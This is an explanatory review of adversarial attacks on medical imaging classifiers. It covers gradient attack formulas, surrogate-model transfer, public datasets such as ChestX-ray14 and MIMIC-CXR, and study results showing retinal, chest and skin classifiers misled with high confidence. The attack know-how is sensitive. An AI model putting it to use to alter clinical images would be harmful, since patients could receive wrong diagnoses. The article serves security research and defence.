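# Public medical imaging datasets and the risk of adversarial attacks on clinical AI

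## What is an adversarial attack on a medical imaging model, and which materials are public?

A medical image classifier is a program that takes an image, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of the retina, and returns the probability that the patient has a certain disease. Most classifiers today are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train a network, developers feed it images with known diagnoses, compute a number called the loss that measures how wrong its outputs are, and shift the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. They usually start with a network already trained to classify the everyday photographs in ImageNet, a large general collection, and then continue the training on medical images. The first stage is called pre-training.

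In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues built three classifiers this way from one published network, ResNet-50. There was one each for diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina from diabetes), pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) and melanoma. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration approved an algorithm for detecting diabetic retinopathy, the first image-reading algorithm allowed to give a diagnosis without a clinician's input.

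### The attack formulas

An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output, but so slightly that a person sees no relevant change. An altered image of a healthy retina, for example, still looks healthy, but the model's answer changes. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes this from forgery, in which someone adds or removes signs of disease. An adversarial pattern only has to be faint and, unlike a forged tumour, does not need to look like disease.

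Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, write the definition as

$$\hat{x} = x + \delta, \qquad f_\theta(\hat{x}) \neq y, \qquad d(x, \hat{x}) \le \varepsilon$$

Here x is the original image, as a list of pixel intensities, and y is its correct label. The classifier is f, with weights θ. The attacker adds the pattern δ, and d measures the distance between the altered image and the original. The limit on that distance, ε, is called the perturbation budget. Most work in this area measures distance as the largest change to any single pixel (the maximum norm, or ℓ∞), so with a budget of 0.02, each pixel can change by at most 0.02.

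A budget can only be interpreted with its intensity scale. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a budget of 0.02 is about 5 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image and about 1,300 of the 65,535 steps in a 16-bit one. The budget is also only a rough measure of what a person would notice, since the same change might be invisible along the edge of a rib but noticeable in an even patch of grey.

The simplest way to find a harmful pattern is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. It spends the whole budget in one step:

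$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss L would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each rate, so every pixel with a nonzero rate moves by exactly ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. The attack holds the model's weights fixed, whereas training uses gradients to adjust the weights and lower the loss on fixed images.

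Goodfellow and colleagues explain that such a faint change can have a large effect because it adds up over many pixels. A linear model multiplies each pixel by a weight and sums the products into a score. If the image has n pixels and the weights have average magnitude m, an attacker who changes every pixel by ε, matching the sign of its weight, can move the score by ε·m·n. For larger images, the total effect grows with the number of pixels even though the limit per pixel stays the same.

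As a made-up example, suppose a linear model reads a 512 × 512 image, which has 262,144 pixels, and every weight has size 0.001, some positive and some negative. Let ε be 0.02 on the scale from 0 to 1. Moving each pixel by ε against the sign of its weight lowers the score by 0.02 × 0.001 × 262,144, or about 5.24. The logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), turns a score s into a probability. A score of 3 (a 95% probability of disease) therefore drops to −2.24 (about 10%).

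If each pixel instead changes by the same amount but with a random sign, the contributions mostly cancel. The score typically shifts by 0.02 × 0.001 × √262,144, or about 0.01, and the probability stays at 95%. The aligned pattern moves the score 512 times as far with the same strength at every pixel, so a classifier's tolerance of ordinary scanner noise is poor evidence that it would tolerate an attack.

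Deep networks are not linear, so these figures do not apply to them exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such networks are close enough to linear, because designers favour components that behave linearly and so are easy to train. Dong and colleagues also describe a later explanation, by Ilyas and colleagues, in which models learn patterns that help to predict the label in the training data but break under tiny changes. Under that explanation, the weakness depends more on the training images, so it matters more who else has them.

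Because a deep network's response bends, a direction that raises the loss at first may stop doing so further along. Projected gradient descent deals with this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient at each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test of a model's resistance:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

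The image after t steps is xᵗ, and α is the step size, normally smaller than ε. S is the set of allowed perturbations, here those that change no pixel by more than ε, so x + S is the set of permitted images around the original. Π is projection, which replaces an image outside the permitted set with the nearest one inside it, here by clipping each pixel to its limit. With ε at 0.02 and α at 0.005, a pixel that moves the same way every time reaches its limit after four steps, and clipping keeps it there on the fifth. Mądry and colleagues restart the search from many random points inside the permitted set to check that it has not settled on a poor answer.

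Notation varies between papers. Finlayson and colleagues use ε for the step size, so anyone comparing studies has to check what ε means in each. The method can also attack models for tasks other than classification, such as outlining a tumour, if L is replaced with the loss for that task.

### What the attacker knows

Both formulas contain θ, the weights of the target model, which is the model the attacker wants to mislead. This is a practical obstacle because the weights may be stored on a company's server. An attack is white-box if the attacker has the weights and can compute the gradient directly, and black-box if the attacker lacks them and has to work without computing it directly.

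An attacker who does not have the target model's weights can query the model, submitting images and using the outputs to work out which changes help. The attacker can also use a surrogate model, which is one the attacker controls. The attacker puts the surrogate's weights into the formula in place of θ, designs the altered image on the surrogate, and then submits it to the target. Success depends on transferability, the degree to which an adversarial example made on one model also misleads another. An attacker can combine querying with a surrogate. An attacker can also use a universal perturbation, a fixed pattern that causes errors when added to many different images, so that each patient's image does not need a new calculation.

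Bortsova and colleagues consider the black-box attack the most realistic case for medical systems. This judgement about attackers' circumstances fits proprietary products well, but it fits rather badly when anyone can download the model's weights.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy (NIST, 2025) classifies these attacks as "evasion" and covers the white-box and black-box forms separately. Vassilev, one of its authors, also lists a grey-box form in a presentation of the taxonomy. Attackers can have partial knowledge of a model. Mądry and colleagues, for example, describe a transfer attacker who has no direct access to the target but may know its rough architecture and its training data.

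Public image collections can give an attacker the same training data as the target model. This is called data parity when the attacker's surrogate model and the target are trained on the same data, and data disparity when they are not. Anyone can achieve parity with a model trained only on public images, but not with one trained on a hospital's private archive, unless the archive leaks. Researchers have shown that attacks can succeed on models trained on public data, but that does not establish how much the shared data contributes.

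### The public image collections

*Project Imaging-X* (Tang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues more than 1,000 open-access medical imaging datasets released between 2000 and 2025. Releases increased after 2012, with the rise of deep learning, and surged again from 2023, when developers began to train large general-purpose models that can learn from unlabelled images. *Dataset Collections* (Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues, 2026) assembles 1,034 public datasets of three-dimensional scans alone, with about 565,000 images. The two totals are not directly comparable because each depends on what its compilers count as one dataset.

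Image counts overstate the size of pathology datasets. Pathologists' slides are so large that researchers cut each one into thousands of patches and count every patch as an image. Most public medical datasets still hold only thousands of images, while the largest collections of ordinary photographs hold billions.

The table lists some of the best-known collections and one large recent release.

| Collection | Contents | Size | How to obtain it |
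|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | Chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health | 112,120 images | Free download |
| Kaggle diabetic retinopathy set | Fundus photographs (images of the retina) | 88,702 images | Free download from the competition site Kaggle |
| PatchCamelyon | Small squares cut from slides of lymph nodes | 327,680 patches | Free download |
| ISIC Archive | Photographs of skin lesions | Over 500,000 public images | Free download, with a licence for each image |
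| ReXGradient-160K (2025) | Chest X-rays with radiologists' reports | 273,004 images from 160,000 studies | Licence to sign on the model-sharing site Hugging Face |
| MIMIC-CXR | Chest X-rays with radiologists' reports | 377,110 images from 227,835 studies | Credentialed access |

The figure for the skin archive comes from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which runs the archive. *ReXGradient-160K* (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2025) describes its dataset as the largest public chest X-ray dataset by number of patients, with 109,487 people from 79 medical sites in three US health systems. The public CT-RATE dataset holds 25,692 chest CT scans from 21,304 patients, according to Tang and colleagues. The largest datasets are compilations of earlier ones, such as FOMO300k, which combines roughly 300,000 MRI images from 37 datasets.

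Compiling datasets can hide overlap between them, which bears on data parity. Kirchhoff and colleagues compared compact fingerprints of the images in their collection and found at least 118,000 duplicate pairs, involving 65,000 images. LiTS, a set of liver scans, appears under another name in a well-known segmentation benchmark. It also appears in two other datasets, both of which went into a larger atlas. Two developers can therefore download differently named collections and unknowingly train on scans of some of the same patients. An attacker's surrogate and a company's product could likewise share training data, even if their datasets have different names.

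Datasets described as "publicly available" can have very different conditions of access. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2024), in *MIMIC-CXR Database*, call their collection publicly available. It is free, but only credentialed users who have signed an agreement can open the files. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) classifies the same collection as restricted and ChestX-ray14 as public. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) makes the same distinction and adds an intermediate case, CheXpert, whose X-rays Stanford University releases on request.

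When a dataset is free to download, its holder may not know who has a copy or why. ISIC attaches one of three Creative Commons licences to each image, according to AWS's *International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) Archive* page. The most permissive waives all rights, another requires attribution, and the third also rules out commercial use. These licences govern copying and credit but do not involve any check on who downloads the images.

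Credentialed access screens applicants. To get MIMIC-CXR from PhysioNet, a repository for clinical research data, an applicant must complete a training course in research on human subjects. Under PhysioNet's agreement, users state the general purpose of their work and promise to use the data only for lawful scientific research. They also promise not to share the files or try to identify patients. Once the files are on a user's own computer, compliance depends on the user's honesty and on PhysioNet knowing who the user is.

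Some open collections withhold part of their material. ISIC refuses all requests for the images and labels of its private test sets. Zhang and colleagues keep back 10,000 studies for a public ranking of report-writing systems. Their public files also differ from what a hospital machine produces, because their data agreement required them to shrink each image to a quarter of its original dimensions. MIMIC-CXR supplies images in DICOM, the standard format of hospital imaging systems. An attacker who designs a pattern on a shrunken copy needs it to survive conversion to the target model's input size.

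### Four kinds of openness

Arguments about "open" medical AI often merge open data with three other things that developers can publish or withhold separately.

Open data consists of images and, usually, their labels. An outsider can use them to train a surrogate for the target model, but cannot learn anything about the target's weights from the data alone or determine whether the target was trained on it.

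Open weights are the parameters of a trained model, published for anyone to download. If the target's own weights are public, the attack becomes white-box, and the attacker needs no dataset, only the image to alter. Weights from another medical model can serve as a surrogate, so the attacker does not have to train one. Bortsova and colleagues, for example, published every model from their experiments. Open weights also include pre-trained networks such as ResNet-50, which are not medical models but may be the starting point for both the surrogate and the target.

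Open software is available for both training models and attacking them. Finlayson and colleagues trained their classifiers with Keras, a general programming library for neural networks, and ran projected gradient descent with CleverHans, a public library of attack code. Attack libraries save time, but the two formulas above are short enough that a competent programmer could implement them without one.

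Published design details include the target model's architecture, input image size and image preprocessing. A company can publish all of these in a journal without releasing its data or weights. Finlayson and colleagues expected most medical designs to become public because peer review and regulatory approval reward transparency. They also thought keeping a design secret would hide little, since nearly all the successful published systems were based on a small set of ImageNet networks.

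Some materials can be public while related ones are restricted. PhysioNet restricts who may see its data, but its agreement requires anyone who openly publishes results from them to release the code too. A hospital might fine-tune ResNet-50 on its own archive and publish nothing, keeping its data and weights closed. It would still use the same architecture, training library and pre-trained starting weights as anyone who downloads that network.

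## How much does public training data help an attacker?

When an attack designed on a surrogate model trained on public images works, the images may be only part of the reason, because the surrogate and the target may also share an architecture and pre-trained weights. To measure how much the images contribute, researchers have to change the surrogate's training data and keep everything else the same. The early experiments on medical classifiers did not do this.

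### Attacks on three classifiers built from public images

Finlayson and colleagues trained all three of their classifiers on images anyone could download. The retinal classifier was trained on the Kaggle photographs to identify eyes that needed a referral, meaning those with retinopathy of grade 2 or worse. The chest classifier used the ChestX-ray14 images labelled "pneumothorax" or "no finding", and the skin classifier used benign and malignant pigmented lesions from the ISIC Archive. The researchers kept 12% to 15% of each set for testing.

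The faint-pattern attack used 20 steps of projected gradient descent with a perturbation limit of 0.02, but the paper doesn't state the intensity scale. The black-box version used a surrogate model that was trained independently and had the same architecture as the target.

They also tried adversarial patches, which are conspicuous patterns pasted over part of an image. They optimised a single patch over the whole training set, at random positions and angles, so that it would work on any image. The attacker therefore needs many medical images to design the patch as well as to train the surrogate, and a public collection can supply them for both.

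The table gives the target's accuracy on each kind of image.

| Images given to the target | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Faint pattern, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Faint pattern, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Natural patch (control) | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.37% |

The natural patches served as a control, because any patch hides part of the image and may confuse a classifier for that reason alone. Finlayson and colleagues made them from the real images that the classifier most confidently assigned to the class they wanted it to choose. The chest classifier got 92.1% of images right with a natural patch and 9.7% with an adversarial patch of the same size, so most of the drop in accuracy came from the adversarial patch's design. The faint-pattern attack had no equivalent control.

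The classifiers' average confidence also stayed above 90% in all three tasks on images with faint patterns from the black-box attacks, so a clinic that sent only uncertain cases to a doctor would probably have missed many of the errors.

These results come from a well-equipped attacker. The surrogate had the target's architecture and apparently its ImageNet starting weights, since the researchers built each network from a pre-trained ResNet-50. The researchers do not specify which images the surrogate was trained on, but Bortsova and colleagues classify the experiment as having data parity, along with every other black-box study of medical models they knew of. The collapse of the retinal classifier is therefore the joint effect of shared images, architecture and starting weights.

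### Splitting each collection between attacker and target

Bortsova and colleagues note that, in a 2013 experiment on simple networks that read handwritten digits, attacks transferred much less well between two networks that had learned from different subsets of the data. They tested whether this also holds for medical images, using the Kaggle retinal photographs, ChestX-ray14 and PatchCamelyon.

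They set aside test images and randomly split the rest of each collection into two nearly equal halves, with no patient in both. They always trained the target model on the first half. They trained one surrogate model on that same half (data parity) and another on the second half (data disparity). To test the effect of the attacker having fewer images, they trained a further surrogate on only half of the second half. For the retina, the first half had 39,030 photographs, the second had 39,028, and the reduced set had 19,514.

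The researchers used two architectures, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, so the surrogate's design could match the target's or differ from it. In this part of the study, every network started from random weights, which removed the influence of ImageNet pre-training.

In this study, the attacker could alter an image before it entered the network but could not query the target model or see its weights. Without queries, the attacker got no feedback on patterns that failed, which made this a strict test of the surrogate model.

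The budget was 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1. The same number on a scale from 0 to 1 would allow twice as much change. Bortsova and colleagues tried budgets from 0.01 to 0.06 and chose 0.02 as the largest that still looked subtle to them, although they could already see the changes on X-rays. They judged this by comparing original and altered images side by side, and they acknowledge that a blinded study with medical experts would be a better test.

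To check that the damage came from the design of the adversarial patterns, they also randomly shuffled the pixel values within each pattern, which kept the changes the same but moved them to different places.

The researchers measured performance with the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. An attack can push the AUC below 0.5 by making the model rate diseased images as healthier and healthy images as more diseased, until it usually ranks healthy images above diseased ones. For the X-rays, which can show several conditions at once, they averaged the AUC across labels.

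As expected, the shuffled control patterns had little effect in the single-step attack on the retinal models, lowering the AUC from 0.86 to 0.85, while the original patterns lowered it to 0.44. At the largest perturbation budget, 0.06, shuffled patterns alone lowered it to 0.73, so part of the damage from strong retinal attacks was ordinary image corruption.

### The effect of sharing training images

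The next table gives the AUC under attack, averaged over two attack methods (the single-step method and projected gradient descent) and both target architectures. A lower AUC means a more successful attack.

| Surrogate's architecture | Surrogate's training images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Pathology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same as target | Same half as target | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
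| Same as target | Other half | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Same as target | Half of the other half | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Different | Same half as target | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different | Other half | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Different | Half of the other half | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

When the surrogate and target had the same architecture, the attack did more damage in all three applications if the surrogate was trained on the target's own training images. For retinal images, the attack lowered the AUC by 0.42 when the surrogate was trained on those images and by 0.30 when it was trained on images of other patients, which is about 70% as much. The proportion was about the same for chest X-rays but only 43% for pathology.

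The damage an attack still does matters more to a clinic than the percentage of its effect that was lost. A model with an AUC of 0.56 on altered images is almost as useless as one with an AUC of 0.44, because both are close to guessing. By that standard, keeping the training images private would not have protected the retinal and chest models from an attacker who knew the architecture and had a similar collection of the same size. It would have partly protected the pathology model, which had an AUC of 0.67 and so still ranked two pairs out of three correctly.

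For retinal images, the size of the surrogate's training set mattered more than which patients the images came from. Training the surrogate on other patients' images raised the AUC under attack by 0.12, and halving its training set raised it by a further 0.19. A surrogate trained on fewer images may have learned the task less well. If so, a large public collection helps an attacker even when the target's developer never used it. The effect was smaller but in the same direction for X-rays, and there was none for pathology images.

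Guessing the architecture wrong also weakened the attack. For chest X-rays, it raised the AUC from 0.48 to 0.64 even with the same training images, twice the effect of changing only the images. With the wrong architecture, changing the images as well made almost no further difference (0.64 against 0.65). An outsider who can learn the target's architecture from a journal article may therefore gain more from the article than from the dataset, at least for models like these.

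The supplementary tables of Bortsova and colleagues show that the average results do not apply equally to both networks. When one retinal DenseNet-121 was used to attack another, switching to other patients' images did not weaken the attack. The AUC stayed at 0.45 under the single-step attack and went from 0.53 to 0.51 under projected gradient descent. The average weakening for matched retinal models came entirely from Inception-v3, where the AUC rose from 0.29 to 0.54 under the single-step attack and from 0.51 to 0.74 under projected gradient descent. The main article states that attacks weakened for both architectures, which is not true of the retinal DenseNet-121 pair.

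Each of these values comes from a single trained surrogate. Networks with the same design and data still differ because their starting weights are random, and the study did not repeat the training to measure this variation. In the pathology results, the AUC values for Inception-v3 surrogates are identical to two decimals whether the surrogate was trained on the whole second half or only half of it, for both targets and both attacks. This may be coincidence or a copying error, but it makes the pathology figures weak evidence about the effect of dataset size. The general finding, that identical data usually help and similar data often suffice, is better supported than any one difference in the table.

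### Models that start from ImageNet

Few developers train a medical classifier from random weights, so Bortsova and colleagues repeated the attacks with pre-trained networks. They also imitated a developer with a small private archive by training some targets on only a tenth of the first half of the data. They attacked these targets with surrogates trained on the whole second half. For the retina, the target was trained on 3,906 photographs and the surrogate on 39,028, all from different patients.

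The table shows the AUC before and after the attack for pairs with the same architecture.

| Target's training images | Surrogate's training images | Starting weights of both | Retina | Chest X-ray | Pathology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | First half | Random | 0.86 → 0.44 | 0.75 → 0.48 | 0.87 → 0.41 |
| First half | First half | ImageNet | 0.94 → 0.00 | 0.78 → 0.31 | 0.87 → 0.61 |
| Tenth of first half | Second half | Random | 0.61 → 0.60 | 0.64 → 0.63 | 0.81 → 0.78 |
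| Tenth of first half | Second half | ImageNet | 0.88 → 0.13 | 0.69 → 0.58 | 0.79 → 0.73 |

With shared images and ImageNet weights, the retinal attack completely reversed the target's ranking. This is close to what Finlayson and colleagues found with pre-trained retinal models, where the black-box attack brought the AUC to 0.002. Without the ImageNet weights, the same attack left an AUC of 0.44, so the earlier result probably depended largely on pre-training.

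The attacks worked much better when both models had been pre-trained on ImageNet. When a surrogate with random starting weights attacked a pre-trained retinal model, the target's AUC fell only from 0.94 to 0.80. Shared pre-training even made up for a wrong guess about the target's architecture. Attacks between pre-trained retinal models with different architectures lowered the AUC to 0.24, and were stronger than attacks between models with the same architecture but random starting weights.

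Training on private images can give little protection. One retinal model was trained on a small separate set that had no patients in common with the attacker's data, yet its AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.13 under attack. Under the same conditions, the AUC fell by only 0.11 for the X-ray model and 0.06 for the pathology model. Bortsova and colleagues connect this difference to how much each application gains from pre-training. In the larger experiment, ImageNet weights raised the AUC on unaltered images by 0.08 for retinal models and 0.03 for X-ray models, but did not change it for pathology models. The retinal models apparently kept more of what they had learned from ImageNet, and so were more similar to each other.

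Three applications are too few to show that this pattern holds generally. The experiment also changed two things at once, because the small targets were trained on different patients from the surrogate and on far fewer images than the earlier targets. The experiment had no surrogate trained on the same small set for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the X-ray model's resistance came from its images being private and how much from its training set being small.

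Among the small models that started from random weights, the pathology model is the fairer example of resistance to attack. It worked reasonably well beforehand, with an AUC of 0.81, and lost only 0.03. The retina model also seemed almost immune, but its AUC was only 0.61 before any attack, so it had barely learned the task and an attacker had little to disrupt.

In the retinal attack, the surrogate had learned from more than 39,000 retinal photographs as well as using ImageNet weights, and those photographs came from the same competition as the target's training images. The result therefore does not show that ImageNet weights alone were enough for the attack.

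### Why an attack on one model works on another

Bortsova and colleagues attribute these results to decision boundaries. A decision boundary is the place in the space of all possible images where a classifier's answer changes. An adversarial pattern moves an image across the surrogate's boundary. If the target's boundary is close by, the same change probably moves the image across it too.

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured these distances for handwritten digits and for malware. Starting from an image x, they moved in a fixed direction d until the answer of model f changed:

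$$D_d(f, x) = \min\{\,t > 0 : f(x + t\,d) \neq f(x)\,\}$$

The gap between the boundaries of two models in that direction is then

$$G_d(f_1, f_2, x) = \lvert D_d(f_1, x) - D_d(f_2, x) \rvert$$

For two neural networks that read digits, the average distance to the surrogate's decision boundary in the adversarial direction was 1.64, and the average gap between that boundary and the target's was 0.32. Distance here is the total straight-line change over all pixels, not the largest change to one pixel. On these averages, a change of about 1.96 would cross both boundaries, and the attack used a change of 5. Training the target on adversarial examples widened the gap to 0.63, still far too small to stop the attack.

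They also estimated how many independent directions of change to an image fool a model. For two simple digit-recognition networks, about 44 directions per image fooled the surrogate, and about 25 of those also fooled the target. For convolutional networks, the kind that Bortsova and colleagues used, about 15 directions fooled the surrogate and only about 2 of those also fooled the target. Mixtures of those directions still misled the target 63% of the time.

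Two models' decision boundaries can be close even when the models respond very differently to small changes in an image. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) compared large image classifiers and found that their gradients were almost at right angles, but their boundaries lined up well. Following a surrogate's gradient can therefore lead across the target's boundary, even though that gradient is a poor guide to the target's own.

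Pre-training could bring models' decision boundaries closer together in two ways. Networks with the same architecture start from identical ImageNet weights, and they may also retain features learned from ImageNet. Bortsova and colleagues favour retained features as at least part of the cause, because pre-training also made attacks transfer better between different architectures, which cannot start from identical weights. Closer boundaries would fit their results, but they did not measure the distances between boundaries in their medical models.

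Boundaries might lie close together because the training images contain the same faint clues. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They added a faint pattern to each training photograph that made a standard network assign it to another class, then relabelled the photograph as that class. To a person, every new label looked wrong, such as "cat" for a photograph of a dog. New networks trained on these photographs still classified 43.7% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The faint patterns must therefore carry real information about the classes.

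Ilyas and colleagues then trained five architectures on a dataset of this kind, made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from this dataset. On this account, models trained on independent samples from one source tend to learn the same faint patterns, so an attacker needs only data similar to the target's.

The two halves of the data in Bortsova and colleagues' experiments are independent samples of this kind. This account explains why most of the damage to the retinal and chest models remained when the patients were different, but not why some of it was lost or why the loss was larger in pathology. Perhaps each network also learns quirks of its own training images that another sample would not contain.

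Other work shows limits to this account. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports poor transfer between models trained with labels and models trained by contrastive learning, which teaches a network to recognise altered copies of the same image without using labels. If this holds for medical images, attacks built on a surrogate trained one way could fail against a target trained the other way, even if both learned from identical scans. Tramèr and colleagues also built a version of the digit task in which attacks did not transfer between a linear model and a slightly more complex one, which shows that transfer, though common, is not inevitable. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) lists several other explanations for transfer, including the idea that adversarial examples cluster in dense regions of image space where many models make mistakes.

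### Images from a different source

Bortsova and colleagues tested a mild data disparity. They divided each collection at random, so both halves had the same source, mix of equipment and labelling process. A public collection and a private hospital archive can differ in their cameras or scanners, their patients and the habits of the doctors who labelled the images. These differences would probably weaken the attack further, but the experiment cannot show by how much.

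In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) wanted to test models that large technology companies offer online, but they did not know what data the companies had used and so could not match it when training a surrogate. They therefore built a test from everyday photographs that let them vary the source of the data. For each of three tasks, such as telling cats from dogs, they collected one set of images from Google and another from Bing, removed duplicates and checked the images by hand. They trained networks with three architectures and four ratios between the two classes, then attacked each network using all the others as surrogates.

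Attacks were less effective when the attacker's network and the target differed in data source, class ratio or architecture. Architecture mattered most. Attacks worked better whenever the architectures matched, even if one network was trained on images from Google and the other on images from Bing, and they almost failed when the architectures differed. This agrees with the X-ray results of Bortsova and colleagues, where architecture also mattered more than the data.

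The attacks had limited success even though Alecci and colleagues allowed heavy alterations, requiring an average structural similarity of only 0.4 between the original and altered images, where 1 means identical. The medical attacks at a budget of 0.02 kept the average at 0.92 or higher. Search engines are also an imperfect substitute for hospitals, since Google and Bing both collect photographs from the same web.

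When a target model's training set had four images of the common class for every one of the rare class, Alecci and colleagues could easily make it mistake a rare image for a common one, but the opposite error was very hard to produce. Their task was telling men from women, but the result may be particularly relevant to screening, where most patients are healthy. If diagnostic models behave the same way, an attacker would find it easier to hide a rare disease than to make a healthy patient appear to have one. Developers often rebalance the classes during training, as Bortsova and colleagues did for the retinal photographs, and this could reduce the difference.

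Researchers in other fields have adopted the same distinctions. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) separates attacks across datasets from attacks across architectures, on the grounds that attackers rarely have data from the same distribution as the defender's.

### Newer architectures

Inception-v3 (2016) and DenseNet-121 (2017) are convolutional networks, which build up image features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Many newer models are vision transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image directly.

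*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) compared four convolutional networks and three transformers on images of skin, tissue, retinas and chests. Adversarial images made with one convolutional network fooled other convolutional networks in 72.0% to 82.4% of cases, and those made with one transformer fooled other transformers in 91.1% to 93.4%. These results suggest that moving to transformers could make medical AI easier to attack. But the study measured transfer only within each family, so it does not show whether images made with a convolutional network would fool a transformer.

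The study by Curl and colleagues also cannot show how much public medical data help an attacker, because none of its seven models was trained on medical data. The researchers ran networks with ImageNet weights on the medical images without further training, so the surrogates and targets had only ImageNet in common as training data.

That design creates a larger problem for the success rates. A network without medical training has not learned to match images to diagnoses, so it should make many errors before any attack. Curl and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever the target misclassifies the altered image, and they do not report accuracy on unaltered images. A model that guessed evenly among the nine tissue types in one of their datasets would be wrong 89% of the time with no attack.

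The effect of the perturbation budget also suggests that many of the errors were present before the attack. When Curl and colleagues raised the budget sixteenfold, from 2/255 to 32/255, black-box success stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% for convolutional networks and between 91.4% and 92.8% for transformers. They conclude that success is largely independent of the size of the change, but pre-existing errors are a simpler possible explanation. In the experiments of Bortsova and colleagues, whose models had learned their tasks, the budget made a clear difference. Under the single-step attack, the pathology AUC fell from 0.70 at a budget of 0.01 to 0.33 at 0.06.

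Other studies avoid the problem by attacking only images that the model already classifies correctly. Alecci and colleagues did this. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) uses everyday photographs and attacks only those that every surrogate and every target model classifies correctly. According to that paper, a permissive choice of models can also exaggerate transfer.

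Curl and colleagues report their highest black-box success rate, 92.3%, for an attack that combines the gradients of all the surrogates in a family. Each network in the family serves as both surrogate and target, so the combination appears to include the target's own gradient. If it does, the attack is partly white-box, and its success rate is a poor guide to what an attacker without access to the target could achieve.

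Models that outline organs or tumours in three-dimensional scans provide better evidence on transfer between families. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models* (2024) attacked convolutional, transformer and hybrid networks with examples made on one another. SwinUNETR, a hybrid of convolutional and transformer components, was the best surrogate on three of the four datasets. Its average success rate was 50.18% on one set of abdominal CT scans but 16.11% on another dataset, Hecktor, so a transfer rate measured on one kind of scan is a poor guide to the risk for a different kind.

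## Can an attacker manage without medical images?

Withholding a dataset hinders only attackers who have no good substitute for it. Researchers have tried using everyday photographs, the target model's outputs, and open models not built for medicine. Some of these substitutes remove the need for a collection of medical images, but the attacker then needs something else, such as the target's weights or a very large number of queries.

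### Patterns made from scans and from photographs

Designing a universal perturbation, a fixed pattern that works on many images, usually requires many images. In *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021) used the target's training images, so their results are a baseline for attackers who have less data. They attacked classifiers for seven kinds of skin lesion, pneumonia in chest X-rays, and three diseases in optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the retina in cross-section. For each task, they fine-tuned networks with seven architectures, all pre-trained on ImageNet.

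They started with a blank pattern and went through the training images in random order. At each image, they used the target's weights to compute a fast-gradient-sign step, added it to the pattern, and kept the total within a size limit. They then added the finished pattern to test images that had played no part in its design, and measured the fooling rate:

$$R_f = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbb{1}\big[C(x) \neq C(x+\rho)\big]$$

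X is the set of test images, C(x) is the class the model gives to image x, and ρ is the pattern. The bracket equals 1 if the pattern changes the class and 0 if it doesn't, so the fooling rate is the share of images whose class changes.

Hirano and colleagues limited the size of the adversarial change to a percentage of the size of an average image, where size is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel intensities. At their 4% limit, the typical change to a pixel of a chest X-ray works out to about 5.5 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image.

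With Inception-v3, the pattern changed 92.2% of labels on skin images and 81.7% on X-rays at the 4% limit, and 70.2% on OCT scans at the 6% limit. Random patterns of the same size changed 14.1%, 2.4% and 1.0% of labels, respectively.

These universal patterns were much weaker against other architectures. The ones Hirano and colleagues designed on Inception-v3 changed, on average, about 45% of the other networks' labels on skin images, 10% on X-rays and 2% on OCT scans. All the networks had been pre-trained on ImageNet and then trained on the same images, so even an attacker with the target's exact data would have gained little from a universal pattern made on the wrong architecture.

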